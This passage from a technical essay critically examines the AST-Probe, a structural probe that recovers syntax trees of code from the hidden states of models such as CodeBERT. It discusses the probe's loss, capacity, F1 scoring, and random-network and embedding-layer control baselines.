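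Even the ranking loss asks for more than the tree. Three gaps can be ranked in six ways, but four tokens have only five binary trees, since the rankings (1, 3, 2) and (2, 3, 1) both split in the middle first and lead to the same tree. In a long program, the loss compares gaps in unrelated functions or branches whose relative order makes no difference to the result. The AST-Probe therefore has to find something like a common scale of height for the whole program. (When two true heights are equal, the sign is zero and the pair adds a constant 1, which has no effect on training.)

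$L_c$ and $L_u$ are cross-entropy losses, the usual choice for training a classifier. The probe turns the dot products into probabilities $p(v)$ that add up to 1,

$$p(v) = \frac{\exp\bigl((Bh_{i-1} - Bh_i)\cdot v\bigr)}{\sum_{v' \in C} \exp\bigl((Bh_{i-1} - Bh_i)\cdot v'\bigr)},$$

and the loss for the gap is $-\log p$ of the correct label. $L_u$ does the same for single tokens.

The last part is the orthogonality penalty. $BB^T$ contains the dot products of the rows of $B$ with each other, and it equals the identity matrix $I$ exactly when the rows are orthonormal. The penalty is the sum of the squared deviations from $I$, weighted heavily by $\lambda = 5$. All four parts share the matrix $B$, so training fits a single subspace to both the tree's shape and its labels.

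The correct trees come from tree-sitter, a parsing tool. The probe trains on 20,000 snippets for each programming language. Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado leave out snippets that contain syntax errors or are longer than 512 tokens.

### How much the probe could work out by itself

The probe's weights are the matrix $B$ and the label vectors, which gives

$$m_1 m_2 + m_2\,(|C| + |U|)$$

in total, where $|C|$ and $|U|$ are the numbers of distinct labels. With 768 and 128 dimensions, $B$ has $768 \times 128 = 98{,}304$ weights. Each label adds 128 more, so a hundred labels would add 12,800. The orthonormal rows remove some of this freedom, because choosing a 128-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space takes only $128 \times 640 = 81{,}920$ independent numbers. A square matrix of the kind Hewitt and Manning used in their main experiment would have 589,824 weights at this size.

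Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado argue that their probe counts as simple because its size grows only in proportion to $m_2$. They are right about the size, but the number of weights in a probe is a poor guide to which functions it can learn. The AST-Probe's structure is a better one. Each predicted distance and each label in $c$ depends only on two adjacent hidden states, and each label in $u$ depends on only one. The trained part of the probe therefore never compares a token with anything beyond its immediate neighbours. Only the final splitting step, which has no learned weights, combines the predictions.

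The parser of Shen and colleagues predicts nearly the same lists as the AST-Probe, but it has three layers between the words and the predictions that the AST-Probe leaves out. Two recurrent layers pass information along the whole sentence, and a convolutional layer combines neighbouring positions. The parser's word vectors start out random, though it receives part-of-speech tags from another program. After training on 45,000 parsed sentences, it reaches an F1 of 91.8. A probe with such layers could likewise learn to parse, instead of reading out a tree already present in the hidden states.

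The label predictions are especially limited. The score for a label $v$ splits into one term for each token:

$$(Bh_{i-1} - Bh_i)\cdot v \;=\; Bh_{i-1}\cdot v \;-\; Bh_i \cdot v.$$

An `=` on the right of a gap can raise the score of `assignment`, but only by the same amount whatever token is on the left. The score therefore can't reflect a meaning that the two tokens have only in combination. The distance is a little more flexible, because expanding the square produces a term $-2\,(Bh_{i-1})\cdot(Bh_i)$ that depends on both tokens jointly, so the probe can learn that certain tokens belong close together.

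None of this makes the probe powerless without context. Imagine that every token had the same vector wherever it occurred. Each pair of neighbours would then have a fixed distance, say these four:

| Gap | Fixed distance |
|---|---|
| `x` – `+` | 4 |
| `+` – `x` | 3 |
| `x` – `*` | 2 |
| `*` – `x` | 1 |

For `x + x * x` the list is (4, 3, 2, 1), and for `x * x + x` it is (2, 1, 4, 3). In both cases the splitting step keeps the multiplication together, as operator precedence requires. It uses only four fixed numbers, which carry no information about the rest of the expression.

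This approach fails when the code contains parentheses. In `x * (x + x)`, the first split has to fall between `x` and `*`, so that gap needs a larger distance than the one between `x` and `+`. In `x * x + x`, it needs a smaller one. Fixed distances can't satisfy both, so the vectors for `x` and `+` have to differ depending on whether they are inside parentheses. Adding a position to each vector isn't enough, because a position doesn't indicate whether a parenthesis is open. The probe never processes the parenthesis and the `+` together, so it can't supply this information. The vectors must already contain it, as with "store" and "was" in the English experiment.

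Because of this limit, the AST-Probe is more likely than most probes to be reading out structure, at least where the tree depends on distant tokens. Where neighbouring tokens are enough, the probe can work out a fair amount of the tree itself. For example, `break` always sits under `break_statement`, so the probe can get that label right from the token's identity alone. `return` is harder, because it takes on the label `return_statement` only when no value follows it.

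### Differences from the 2019 probe

Both probes measure squared distances after a linear map, but they differ in most other respects:

| | 2019 probe | AST-Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | links between words | labelled constructs above tokens |
| Linear map | any matrix | orthonormal rows |
| Distances predicted | all pairs of words | neighbouring tokens only |
| Training target | number of links | order of heights |
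| Labels | none | one per gap and one per token |
| Tree built by | minimum spanning tree | splitting at the largest distance |

For thirteen tokens, the 2019 probe would fit 78 distances, one for each pair of tokens, while the AST-Probe predicts 12, one for each pair of neighboring tokens. The AST-Probe is trained to get the relative sizes of those 12 distances right, but not to predict how close the `for` at the top of a loop is to the last token of the loop's body. Its success would therefore not establish for code the strict claim that Hewitt and Manning tested for English. However, the AST-Probe also has to recover the names of constructs, which the 2019 probe didn't do.

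With the decomposition used in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2020), we can see exactly what the AST-Probe loses by using a projection. Any matrix $B$ can be written as $UDV^T$, where $U$ and $V$ are rotations (or reflections) and $D$ stretches or shrinks each axis. $U$ doesn't change any distances, so the 2019 probe amounts to applying $V^T$ and then multiplying each axis by its own factor. In the AST-Probe, those factors can only be 1 for the 128 directions it keeps and 0 for the other 640, so it can't give one kept direction twice the weight of another.

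When Limisiewicz and Mareček trained their version, a rotation with free factors, on BERT-large, it matched the ordinary probe on dependency distances, with correlations of 0.842 and 0.843. It was slightly worse at memorising random trees. On the training data, its correlation with random distances was 0.220, compared with 0.242 for the ordinary probe, and its correlation with random depths was 0.136, compared with 0.206. This mildly supports using orthogonality to guard against memorising. But the two probes can represent the same distances, so the improvement probably comes from how training proceeds. The experiment also doesn't show the effect of removing the free factors, as the AST-Probe does.

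The missing factors could matter for the controls. A projection never lengthens a vector, so a predicted distance can't exceed the squared distance between the original hidden states. But the ranking loss requires a margin of 1. If a model's neighbouring vectors lie very close together, the AST-Probe can't reach that margin, whereas an unrestricted matrix could enlarge the distances. The order of the distances, and therefore the tree, may still be right. However, two sets of vectors with equally good information about syntax could train the probe differently just because one set is more spread out.

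### Scoring a predicted tree

UUAS doesn't suit an AST, because it counts links between words and an AST has none. Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado score constituents instead. A constituent is an inner node's label together with the first and last token it covers, so the correct tree for the two-line example has four:

- `block`, from `selected` to `break`
- `expression_statement`, from `selected` to `element`
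- `assignment`, from `selected` to `element`
- `break_statement`, from `break` to `break`

The ∅ nodes don't count, since they disappear before scoring. A predicted constituent is correct only if its label and both ends match. Precision is the share of predicted constituents that are correct, recall is the share of true constituents that the prediction contains, and F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

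In the paper's example of a faulty prediction, the predicted tree has `block` and `expression_statement` in the right places. However, it has `augmented_assignment` (the label for statements such as `c += 1`) instead of `assignment`, and nothing above `break`. Two of the three predicted constituents are correct, so precision is 2/3. The true tree has four constituents, so recall is 2/4. F1 is 4/7, or about 0.57.

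Both mistakes in this case are wrong labels, one in $c$ and one in $u$, so the predicted distances could have been perfect. The earlier prediction (1, 2, 3) had perfect labels but one ranking error, and it scores 2/4 on both measures, for an F1 of 0.5. F1 alone therefore doesn't show whether a probe got the tree's shape wrong or only its labels.

A very simple pattern of distances can also produce a high F1. If we replace the true distances in the thirteen-token loop with the numbers from 12 down to 1 and keep the correct labels, the rebuilt tree branches to the right at every token. `comparison_operator` then wrongly extends to the end of the program, but the other six constructs still cover the right tokens, so F1 is 6/7, or about 0.86.

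## How far do trained code models outscore the two controls?

A fixed pattern of distances can get a high F1, so a code model's score is hard to interpret without knowing what the same method gets from vectors that shouldn't contain the tree. Two studies from 2022 made this comparison for code. *What Do They Capture?* (Wan, Sui and colleagues, 2022) applied the 2019 structural probe to CodeBERT and its successor GraphCodeBERT, which also learns from data flow between variables. A few months later, the AST-Probe paper added a second control and tested more models.

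### The 2019 probe on Python code

Wan and colleagues kept Hewitt and Manning's probe and loss and changed only the tree, so the distance between two tokens is now the number of links between them in the AST. In a loop header, `for` and `in` are 2 apart, because the path goes up to their shared parent and back down. They scored the probe with the distance correlation from the English experiment, which is the Spearman correlation between predicted and true distances.

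| Representation | Correlation, Python |
|---|---|
| CodeBERT-0 (uncontextualized embeddings) | 0.60 |
| CodeBERT, layer 1 | 0.69 |
| CodeBERT, layer 5 | 0.85 |
| GraphCodeBERT, layer 5 | 0.86 |

The fifth layer was the best in both models. Wan and colleagues took the 0.25 gap between layers 0 and 5 as confirmation that a transformer can capture the syntax of code. But comparing with layer 0 can't separate what a model learned in training from what any network gains by mixing information between tokens. In English, Proj0's random mixing alone raised the correlation from 0.44 to 0.73. Wan and colleagues didn't test a random network, so an unknown part of their 0.25 gap could also come from mixing alone.

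They also left out the LINEAR chain, which reached 0.58 in English. A probe might get much of the 0.60 just by using CodeBERT-0's position vectors to estimate how far apart two tokens are in the text.

The correlation also does not show that the probe can rebuild a tree. Distances between tokens are enough to rebuild a dependency tree, because two nodes are neighbours exactly when their distance is 1. Wan and colleagues apply the same argument to ASTs, but there all the tokens are leaves, and two leaves are always at least two links apart, so no pair of tokens would qualify. The distances between leaves still determine most of the tree's shape, but recovering it takes a different algorithm, and Wan and colleagues report only the correlation for this probe.

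The paper interprets GraphCodeBERT's lead of 0.01 as a sign that building structure into training helps. This is thin evidence, because the paper's text and table differ by the same amount on CodeBERT's fifth layer (0.84 and 0.85).

### Trees without a trained probe

A method with no learned weights can't learn to parse, which makes another of Wan and colleagues' experiments interesting here. For every two neighbouring tokens, they measured either how much the hidden states differed or how differently the two tokens spread their attention over the program. They then split the program at the largest difference and repeated this within each part, as the AST-Probe does with its predicted distances. For comparison, they built trees by splitting at random, in the middle, or always at one end. The F1 scores, out of 100, are for Python:

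| Source of the tree | F1 |
|---|---|
| Balanced splits | 16.79 |
| Random splits | 16.93 |
| Always branching left | 18.49 |
| CodeBERT-0 | 19.13 |
| Always branching right | 26.36 |
| CodeBERT | 45.37 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 51.34 |

Right-branching trees, which ignore the program's content, beat the uncontextualized layer-0 embeddings by 7 points. CodeBERT therefore leads the layer-0 embeddings by 26 points but the right-branching trees by only 19. On parameter lists, CodeBERT scored slightly lower than the right-branching trees (40.99 against 44.07 per cent).

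When Wan and colleagues adjusted the distances to make the trees lean to the right, CodeBERT's score rose to 50.18 and GraphCodeBERT's to 54.80. They infer that the models don't capture the rightward lean of real ASTs very well. But the adjustment lowered CodeBERT's score on assignments from 70.47 to 56.12 per cent.

These F1 scores are not comparable with the AST-Probe's. Wan and colleagues represent each inner node by two of the tokens below it, picked at random where there is a choice, so even a correct node can fail to match. They also compare binary trees with ASTs that aren't binary. A binary tree over the thirteen-token loop has twelve inner nodes and the AST has seven, so even if all seven matched, F1 would be 14/19, or about 74 out of 100. Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado criticise the measure for both reasons. Comparisons between rows are more reliable than any single score,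 because every method in the table produces binary trees.

The trained models had an advantage over the baselines because Wan and colleagues tried different layers, attention heads and distance functions and reported only the best result for each model. Attention alone has 312 possible settings, given twelve layers, twelve heads plus their average, and two ways to compare attention. Choosing the best of these is a mild form of fitting. It could hardly produce a 19-point lead by luck, but an untrained CodeBERT searched in the same way would have been a fairer baseline.

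The same objection applies more strongly to their analysis of the attention weights. They took all pairs of non-adjacent tokens with a weight above 0.3 and counted how many had the same parent in the AST. In CodeBERT's best head, 67.25 per cent did. But this is the highest of 144 heads, and they don't report how many pairs would share a parent by chance or in a network with random weights.

### The AST-Probe and its two controls

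Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado ask whether their probe can learn to parse from any informative representation of code. They use "informative" even for simple vectors that contain little information.

The programs come from CodeSearchNet, a large collection of functions from GitHub. Each of the three languages (Python, JavaScript and Go) has 20,000 samples for training, 4,000 for testing and 2,000 for validation, which are used to decide when to stop training. Each combination of language, model and layer has its own probe, trained for at most 20 passes through the data.

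Both controls come from CodeBERT. CodeBERT-0 is that model's trained embedding layer alone. CodeBERTrand keeps this embedding layer and adds twelve transformer layers with random weights above it.

The five trained models are CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, the CodeT5 encoder, the six-layer CodeBERTa, and RoBERTa, which was trained on English text. The table gives F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 1, with the best layer in parentheses.

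| Representation | Python | JavaScript | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT-0 | 0.357 | 0.366 | 0.459 |
| CodeBERTrand | 0.371 (10) | 0.364 (11) | 0.469 (11) |
| CodeBERT | 0.751 (5) | 0.719 (5) | 0.813 (5) |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.755 (4) | 0.720 (4) | 0.822 (5) |
| CodeT5 | 0.702 (7) | 0.671 (6) | 0.779 (8) |
| RoBERTa | 0.684 (5) | 0.658 (8) | 0.765 (5) |
| CodeBERTa | 0.668 (4) | 0.646 (5) | 0.785 (4) |

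Every trained model is far ahead of both controls in every language. In Python, CodeBERT's gap is 0.394 over its own embeddings and 0.380 over the random network. Subtracting CodeBERTrand's score from each trained model's gives these gaps (from the unrounded scores):

| Model | Python | JavaScript | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.380 | 0.354 | 0.344 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.384 | 0.355 | 0.353 |
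| CodeT5 | 0.331 | 0.306 | 0.310 |
| RoBERTa | 0.313 | 0.294 | 0.296 |
| CodeBERTa | 0.297 | 0.282 | 0.315 |

Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado call their probe valid because of these gaps. The earlier objections to that inference still apply, but the one premise they measured looks very well supported.

It makes almost no difference which of the two controls one subtracts. Twelve random layers add 0.014 to the embeddings' score in Python and 0.010 in Go, and take away 0.002 in JavaScript. In English, by contrast, the choice between ELMo0 and Proj0 made a difference of 33 points, partly because ELMo0 lacks word order. (The low score of the random transformer needs an explanation of its own, which comes in the next part.)

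CodeBERT's higher F1 for Go than for Python can mislead, because the controls also score higher on Go and the gap is smaller. Go's trees may be easier to guess. But a starting score of 0.469 also leaves less room to improve than one of 0.371. CodeBERT covers 65 per cent of the remaining distance to a perfect score for Go, 60 per cent for Python and 56 per cent for JavaScript. Go therefore ranks last by raw gap but first by share of the remaining distance, so comparisons between languages on this evidence are shaky.

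### What the controls get wrong

In Python, CodeBERT's precision and recall are nearly equal, at 0.740 and 0.766, but CodeBERT-0 has a precision of 0.326 and a recall of 0.400. Dividing recall by precision gives roughly the number of constituents the probe predicts for each true one. This ratio is 1.04 for CodeBERT and 1.23 for both CodeBERT-0 and the random network, so the probe predicts about 23 per cent too many constituents for the two controls, which F1 alone does not show. It seems to put construct names in many gaps where the empty label ∅ belongs.

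Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado illustrate the difference with a short function:

```python
def maximum(a, b):
    if a > b:
        return a
    return b
```

The probe rebuilds this tree from GraphCodeBERT's fourth layer with perfect precision and misses only one of the two `block` nodes. It gets several constructs wrong when working from the random network's tenth layer, and it adds a `dictionary_splat_pattern`, the label for parameters such as `**kwargs`, though the function has no such parameters.

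They don't score the shape of the trees and the labels separately, and they leave an analysis of which constituents the probe misses to future work. We therefore can't tell whether the gap of 0.38 comes mainly from better splits, better labels or both. A right-branching baseline, like the one Wan and colleagues used, would have helped. Such a tree with correct labels scored 0.86 on the thirteen-token loop, which is above CodeBERT's average, though a probe has to predict its labels.

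### The best layers

In Python, every trained model's F1 rises from the lower layers to a peak and then falls. The JavaScript and Go curves have a similar shape. CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT peak at layer 4 or 5 of 12, CodeT5 between layers 6 and 8, and RoBERTa at layer 5 or 8. Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado summarise this as a peak in the middle layers, which describes CodeBERTa only loosely because its best layers are the fourth and fifth of six.

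Their result agrees with Wan and colleagues', who found the peak at layer 5 with a different probe. The random network's best layer in Python is only 0.014 above the embeddings, so mixing in context without training barely improves the score at any depth. If the trained layers helped only by mixing in more context, we would expect the score to keep rising through the top layers, or at least to level off. The fall suggests that the upper layers encode the tree less accessibly than the middle ones, perhaps because they prepare the model's predictions.

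### Why a larger subspace lowers the score

Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado then took each model's best layer and varied the subspace from 8 to 512 dimensions in powers of two. F1 peaked between 64 and 128 dimensions. They conclude that the models store syntax compactly, in about 8 to 17 per cent of their 768 dimensions.

At first sight the drop is odd, because a larger subspace gives the probe more information. The reason is that the rows of $B$ have to be orthonormal. If $B$ had all 768 rows, it would be a square matrix with $B^T B = I$, and then

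$$\lVert Bx - By \rVert^2 = (x-y)^T B^T B\,(x-y) = \lVert x - y \rVert^2$$

for any two hidden states $x$ and $y$. Such a matrix only rotates or reflects the space. Every predicted distance would equal the raw distance between the hidden states, whatever training did to $B$.

A toy example shows what the probe loses. The program is `selected = element` followed by `break`, and its true distances are (2, 1, 3). Each hidden state has two numbers, and we assume the first reflects syntax and the second reflects something irrelevant.

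| Token | Hidden state |
|---|---|
| `selected` | (0, 0) |
| `=` | (2, 0) |
| `element` | (1, 4) |
| `break` | (4, 4) |

A one-dimensional probe can keep the first number and drop the second, which gives squared distances of 4, 1 and 9, in the right order. A two-dimensional orthonormal probe has to keep both numbers, so the squared distances are 4, 17 and 9 under every rotation. The first split then falls between `=` and `element`, in the middle of the assignment.

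The labels don't suffer in the same way. With a square $B$,

$$(Bh_{i-1} - Bh_i)\cdot v = (h_{i-1} - h_i)\cdot (B^T v),$$

and training can turn $B^T v$ into any vector it likes, so the probe has a full linear classifier for labels. The fall at large sizes must therefore come mostly from the distances. At the other end, 8 dimensions are very few for telling many construct names apart, so the labels may account for part of the rise.

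Nobody ran the probe at 768 dimensions. The largest size tried was 512, which still lets the probe discard 256 directions, and the score had already dropped by then. Wan and colleagues built trees without a trained probe, and one of their methods comes close to the untested case. It splits programs by the plain distance between neighbouring hidden states, which is the distance the AST-Probe would measure at 768 dimensions. This method did worse than the attention-based ones, which Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado attribute to irrelevant information in the full vectors.

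The falling half of the curve therefore reflects the probe more than the models. Hewitt and Manning's unrestricted matrix could shrink a distracting direction without dropping it, and their scores levelled off at a similar size instead of falling. The rising half is better evidence that the models store syntax compactly, since it shows that the probe doesn't need dimensions beyond the first 64 or 128.

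The experiment on probe size covered only the five trained models. The scores for the two controls, CodeBERT-0 and CodeBERTrand, all come from 128-dimensional probes. That size is close to the best for the trained models but may not be for the controls, so another size might narrow the gap a little.

### One random network for five models

In one brain-imaging experiment, standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. To guard against similar mistakes with neural networks, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes applying the same method to a network with the same architecture and random weights. By that criterion, only CodeBERT has a proper control, because the other four models are compared with a randomly weighted CodeBERT rather than with randomly weighted versions of themselves.

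GraphCodeBERT and RoBERTa are also twelve-layer encoders, so using CodeBERT's controls for them is probably harmless, although their embeddings differ from CodeBERT's. The mismatch is larger for CodeBERTa, which has half as many layers, and for CodeT5. Models in CodeT5's family handle token order inside attention and don't add position vectors to the embeddings. CodeT5's own layer 0 would therefore be a weaker control than CodeBERT-0, and a random CodeT5 might behave differently from a random CodeBERT.

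None of this is likely to remove the gap. A randomly initialised CodeBERTa would have to score 0.67 in Python to match the trained one, and CodeBERTrand scored 0.37. The ranking of the models is less certain. RoBERTa leads CodeBERTa by 0.016 in Python and trails it by 0.019 in Go, and differences of this size could easily come from architecture, vocabulary or vector lengths. Without matched controls, we can't say how much of each model's score comes from its training. The training script in the replication package of Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado accepts layer 0 as a setting, so a layer-0 control for each model would take only one more run per language.

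### Single runs and the choice of layer

Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado report one score for each setting, without standard deviations. They don't mention repeating training runs or using more than one set of random weights for CodeBERTrand, and their replication package's instructions also describe one run per setting. We don't know how much the scores would vary if the experiments were repeated.

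Some recent work measures how much probe accuracy varies between training runs. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of syntax in current language models, trained each probe with three random seeds. For most models the standard deviation in accuracy was between 0.01 and 0.05, but for one version of Gemma it was 0.064, with individual runs from 0.479 to 0.625. Every accuracy is a multiple of 1/48, which suggests a very small test set. The AST-Probe's scores are steadier because it has 4,000 test programs. An average of 4,000 numbers between 0 and 1 has a standard error of at most $0.5/\sqrt{4000}$, or about 0.008, though this leaves out the variation between training runs.

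A gap of 0.28 or more is too large for noise of this kind to explain. Noise could explain GraphCodeBERT's leads over CodeBERT (0.003, 0.001 and 0.008), and Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado say they can't name a winner. It could also explain the 0.014 that the random layers add in Python.

Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado selected the best layer by F1, but their script records F1 only for the test programs and only the loss for the validation programs. They therefore seem to have chosen the layer on the same data that they report, which tends to make scores a little too high. The effect on the gap between CodeBERT and CodeBERTrand should be tiny, because both had twelve layers to choose from. CodeBERT-0 had only one layer, so its score could not be raised this way.

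Another possible problem is that four of the five models trained on CodeSearchNet, the source of the probe's programs, and may have met the test functions before. *On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024) examines the same risk for other code benchmarks, several of which overlap substantially with CodeSearchNet. A model might represent familiar functions better than new ones. But RoBERTa, whose training data were English books and Wikipedia, still has a gap of about 0.3 in all three languages, so familiarity with the test programs can't be the main explanation. (RoBERTa's success also raises the question of what kind of cue it offers the probe, a matter for the discussion of simpler cues.)

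All five models date from 2019 to 2021 and are far smaller than the systems that write code in 2026, so the size of the gap and the position of the peak may differ in those systems. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) probed two newer code models for the types of AST nodes and found that accuracy was highest in the earliest layers, dipped in the middle and recovered towards the top.

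## What can a probe still find in plain embeddings and random networks?

The AST-Probe's F1 on its two controls, CodeBERT-0 and CodeBERTrand, is between 0.36 and 0.47, so the probe recovers a fair part of a program's tree from vectors that contain no learned context. Which explanations a gap over these controls rules out depends on what their vectors contain. CodeBERT-0's vectors encode each token's identity and its position in the program. CodeBERTrand passes these vectors through twelve untrained layers, which can still move information between tokens. The probe scores almost the same on both, although the untrained layers should make CodeBERTrand the harder control to beat.

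### Nested calls without context

Take the Python expression `f(g(h(x)))`. Its ten tokens have nine gaps, and under the AST-Probe's conversion rules every gap has a different height:

| Gap | `f` `(` | `(` `g` | `g` `(` | `(` `h` | `h` `(` | `(` `x` | `x` `)` | `)` `)` | `)` `)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 9 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

The pair `)` `)` occurs twice. At height 4, the call to `h` ends inside the arguments of `g`. At height 7, the call to `g` ends inside the arguments of `f`.

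Suppose first that a token has the same vector wherever it occurs, as in ELMo0. All three closing brackets then share one vector, and the predicted distance for both pairs is

$$\lVert Bh_{)} - Bh_{)} \rVert^2 = 0$$

whatever training does to $B$. The two distances should differ, and both should exceed the one between `x` and `)`. But a squared distance can't be lower than zero, so the three brackets stay together until the splitting procedure has separated everything else. The calls to `g` and `h` and their argument lists all end at one of the first two closing brackets. The probe therefore loses all four constructs (unless a tie happens to break in its favour) and can recover at most two of the six in the expression. The labels fail too, because a difference of zero gives every label the same score.

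A more powerful probe would not help, because any function that receives only these two vectors, even a deep network, returns the same answer for both pairs.

CodeBERT-0 is not quite this poor, because Hernández López and colleagues include positions in layer 0. Apart from a normalisation step, the closing bracket in eighth place has the vector $e + p_8$, where $e$ stands for the bracket and $p_8$ for the position. For two neighbouring brackets,

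$$(e + p_8) - (e + p_9) = p_8 - p_9.$$

The token's identity cancels, and the predicted distance depends only on where in the program the brackets are. The two pairs can now have different distances, so the probe could get `f(g(h(x)))` right. But it can't also get the same expression right without the `x`:

| Expression | Height of `g` `(`, positions 3 and 4 | Height of `)` `)`, positions 8 and 9 |
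|---|---|---|
| `f(g(h(x)))` | 6 | 4 |
| `f(g(h()))` | 5 | 6 |

Both expressions have the same tokens in these four positions, so they have the same layer-0 vectors and the same two predicted distances. The larger distance should be between `g` and `(` in the first expression and between `)` and `)` in the second, so the probe gets at least one expression wrong, whatever it learns.

The embedding control scores low partly because neither the layer-0 vectors nor the AST-Probe can track which brackets are open. The control would reveal a probe that combines tokens in its own layers, as the parser of Shen and colleagues does, but the AST-Probe's formula already shows that it cannot do this.

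The trained model scores higher than the control, CodeBERT-0, so its score must depend on more than token identities, fixed affinities between tokens, and positions. The control's score of 0.357 in Python is a useful estimate of what a probe can score from those cues alone.

The same control is weaker for some newer models. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) lists how six models handle word order. BERT and GPT-2 add position vectors to the token vectors, as CodeBERT does, but ModernBERT and DeBERTa-v3 use positions only inside attention. At layer 0 of ModernBERT, the distance between two identical neighbouring tokens is therefore exactly zero. A study that used this layer as its control could find a larger gap for reasons unrelated to syntax.

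### How an untrained network preserves its input

A network with random weights hasn't learned anything, but its hidden states can still reveal which words are nearby. The clearest case is the LSTM, the recurrent network from which ELMo's BiLSTM layers are built. It reads one word at a time and updates a memory:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the new content at step $t$, the input gate $i_t$ controls how much of it enters the memory, and the forget gate $f_t$ controls how much of the old memory remains. Both gates take values between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. With small random weights and no bias terms, $f_t$ stays close to ½, so the trace of a word roughly halves with every further step. Hewitt and Manning built almost the same weighting by hand for Decay0. The random weights scramble each word's vector consistently, so a probe can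 learn to recognise the result. Reservoir computing, an older branch of machine learning, relies on this. Researchers keep a random network fixed and train only the part that reads its states.

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, showed how misleading a probe's score on a random network can be. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the hidden states of LSTMs, some trained as language models and others left with random embeddings and random layers. They then repeated the experiment with less training data for the probe. The baseline in the table gives each word its most frequent tag in the probe's training data.

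| Share of the probe's training data | Most frequent tag | Untrained LSTM | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.9 | 93.8 | 96.9 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |

Training the language model seems to add only 3.1 points when all the data is used. With one per cent of the data, it adds 20.3 points, and the untrained network falls below the simple baseline. In a second task, which used 1,327 finer labels that describe how a word combines with the words around it, the difference grew from 7.7 to 21.9 points.

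Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe identified the neighbouring words from the untrained hidden states and memorised which combinations went with which tag. To check, they trained probes to predict a nearby word from a single hidden state. These probes were more accurate on the untrained LSTMs than on any trained one. Training had made the neighbouring words harder to recover but their grammatical roles easier.

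For nearby words, this result supports the assumption that a control gives the probe as much raw material as the trained model does. A random LSTM may even give it more. The result also shows that the gap between the trained model and the control depends on how much data the probe is trained on. The AST-Probe trains on 20,000 programs per language. If part of its score on the controls comes from memorising, training it on only 200 programs should reduce that part and widen the gap. The effect might be small, because the AST-Probe has less room to memorise combinations than Zhang and Bowman's probe, which had a hidden layer of 1,000 units. Hernández López and colleagues didn't vary the amount of training data.

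### From random LSTMs to CodeBERTrand

Zhang and Bowman randomised all the weights, whereas Proj0 kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only the BiLSTM above them, which isolates what the BiLSTM learned. Chi, Hewitt and Manning applied this control to transformers in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*. They kept the trained embeddings for word pieces and positions and redrew the attention layers from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the trained weights. Two years later, CodeBERTrand followed the same pattern for code.

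*Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (2023) uses three controls on multilingual BERT. The embedding layer alone shows how much a probe can get without context, for instance from the grammatical relation a word most often has. A completely random model shows what the architecture and the probe's own training contribute. Random layers over trained embeddings show how much the trained layers learned about context.

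For some idea of the sizes, Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023), in *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models*, predicted features such as case and tense in 247 tasks across 42 languages:

| Accuracy (%) | Multilingual BERT | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 90.4 | 91.8 |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | 73.5 | 74.7 |
| Completely random model | 67.0 | 70.1 |
| Always the most frequent label | 41.0 | 41.0 |

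A probe on a completely random multilingual BERT beats always guessing the most frequent label by 26 points, because the probe can learn what each word's random vector stands for. Trained embeddings add 6.5 points, and trained layers add another 16.9. If the most frequent label were the only baseline, all 49 points could be mistaken for an effect of the model's training.

Researchers still use the hybrid in 2026. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) randomises the transformer layers of current models and keeps their trained input embeddings. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) also keeps the layers random in its control, but trains the token embeddings on the probing task together with the small classifier on top. This is a stricter test, because the trained model has to outperform embeddings trained on the task itself rather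 than embeddings from ordinary pretraining.

### Why twelve random layers changed so little

The random BiLSTM raised UUAS by 33.0 points over ELMo0 in English, but the twelve random transformer layers changed the AST-Probe's F1 by at most 1.4 points, even with the best layer chosen for each language. Several differences between the experiments could explain the contrast.

One difference is that ELMo0 starts without word order. A chain that links each word to the next scores 48.9 from word order alone, so any mixing that reveals which words are near each other will raise the score a great deal. Decay0, which only averages nearby vectors, already gains 24.9 of the 33.0 points. CodeBERT-0 already includes positions, so random layers can't add this information again.

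The probes also differ in how much they can use information about which words are close together. The 2019 probe has to pick the true links out of all pairs of words, and closeness helps because many English links join neighbours. It doesn't help the AST-Probe, which measures only adjacent tokens, so every pair is equally close. The AST-Probe has to recover how deep in the tree the boundary between two tokens is, which a blurred copy of the surrounding tokens reveals much less directly.

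The architecture may matter as well. A random LSTM favours nearby words because it reads them in order. Random attention has no such preference. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* gives 0.02 as the usual standard deviation $\sigma$ for random weights in the models it studies. If the entries of each 768-dimensional vector have a spread of about 1, the attention scores then have a standard deviation of roughly

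$$768\,\sigma^2 = 768 \times 0.02^2 \approx 0.31.$$

A token whose score is one standard deviation above the average gets only $e^{0.31} \approx 1.36$ times the weight of an average token. In a program of 50 tokens, this is 2.7 per cent of the attention instead of 2 per cent. Every token therefore receives nearly the same average of the whole program.

An average that is the same for every token is useless to either structural probe. If attention is exactly uniform and adds the same vector $a$ to each hidden state, then

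$$(h_{i-1} + a) - (h_i + a) = h_{i-1} - h_i.$$

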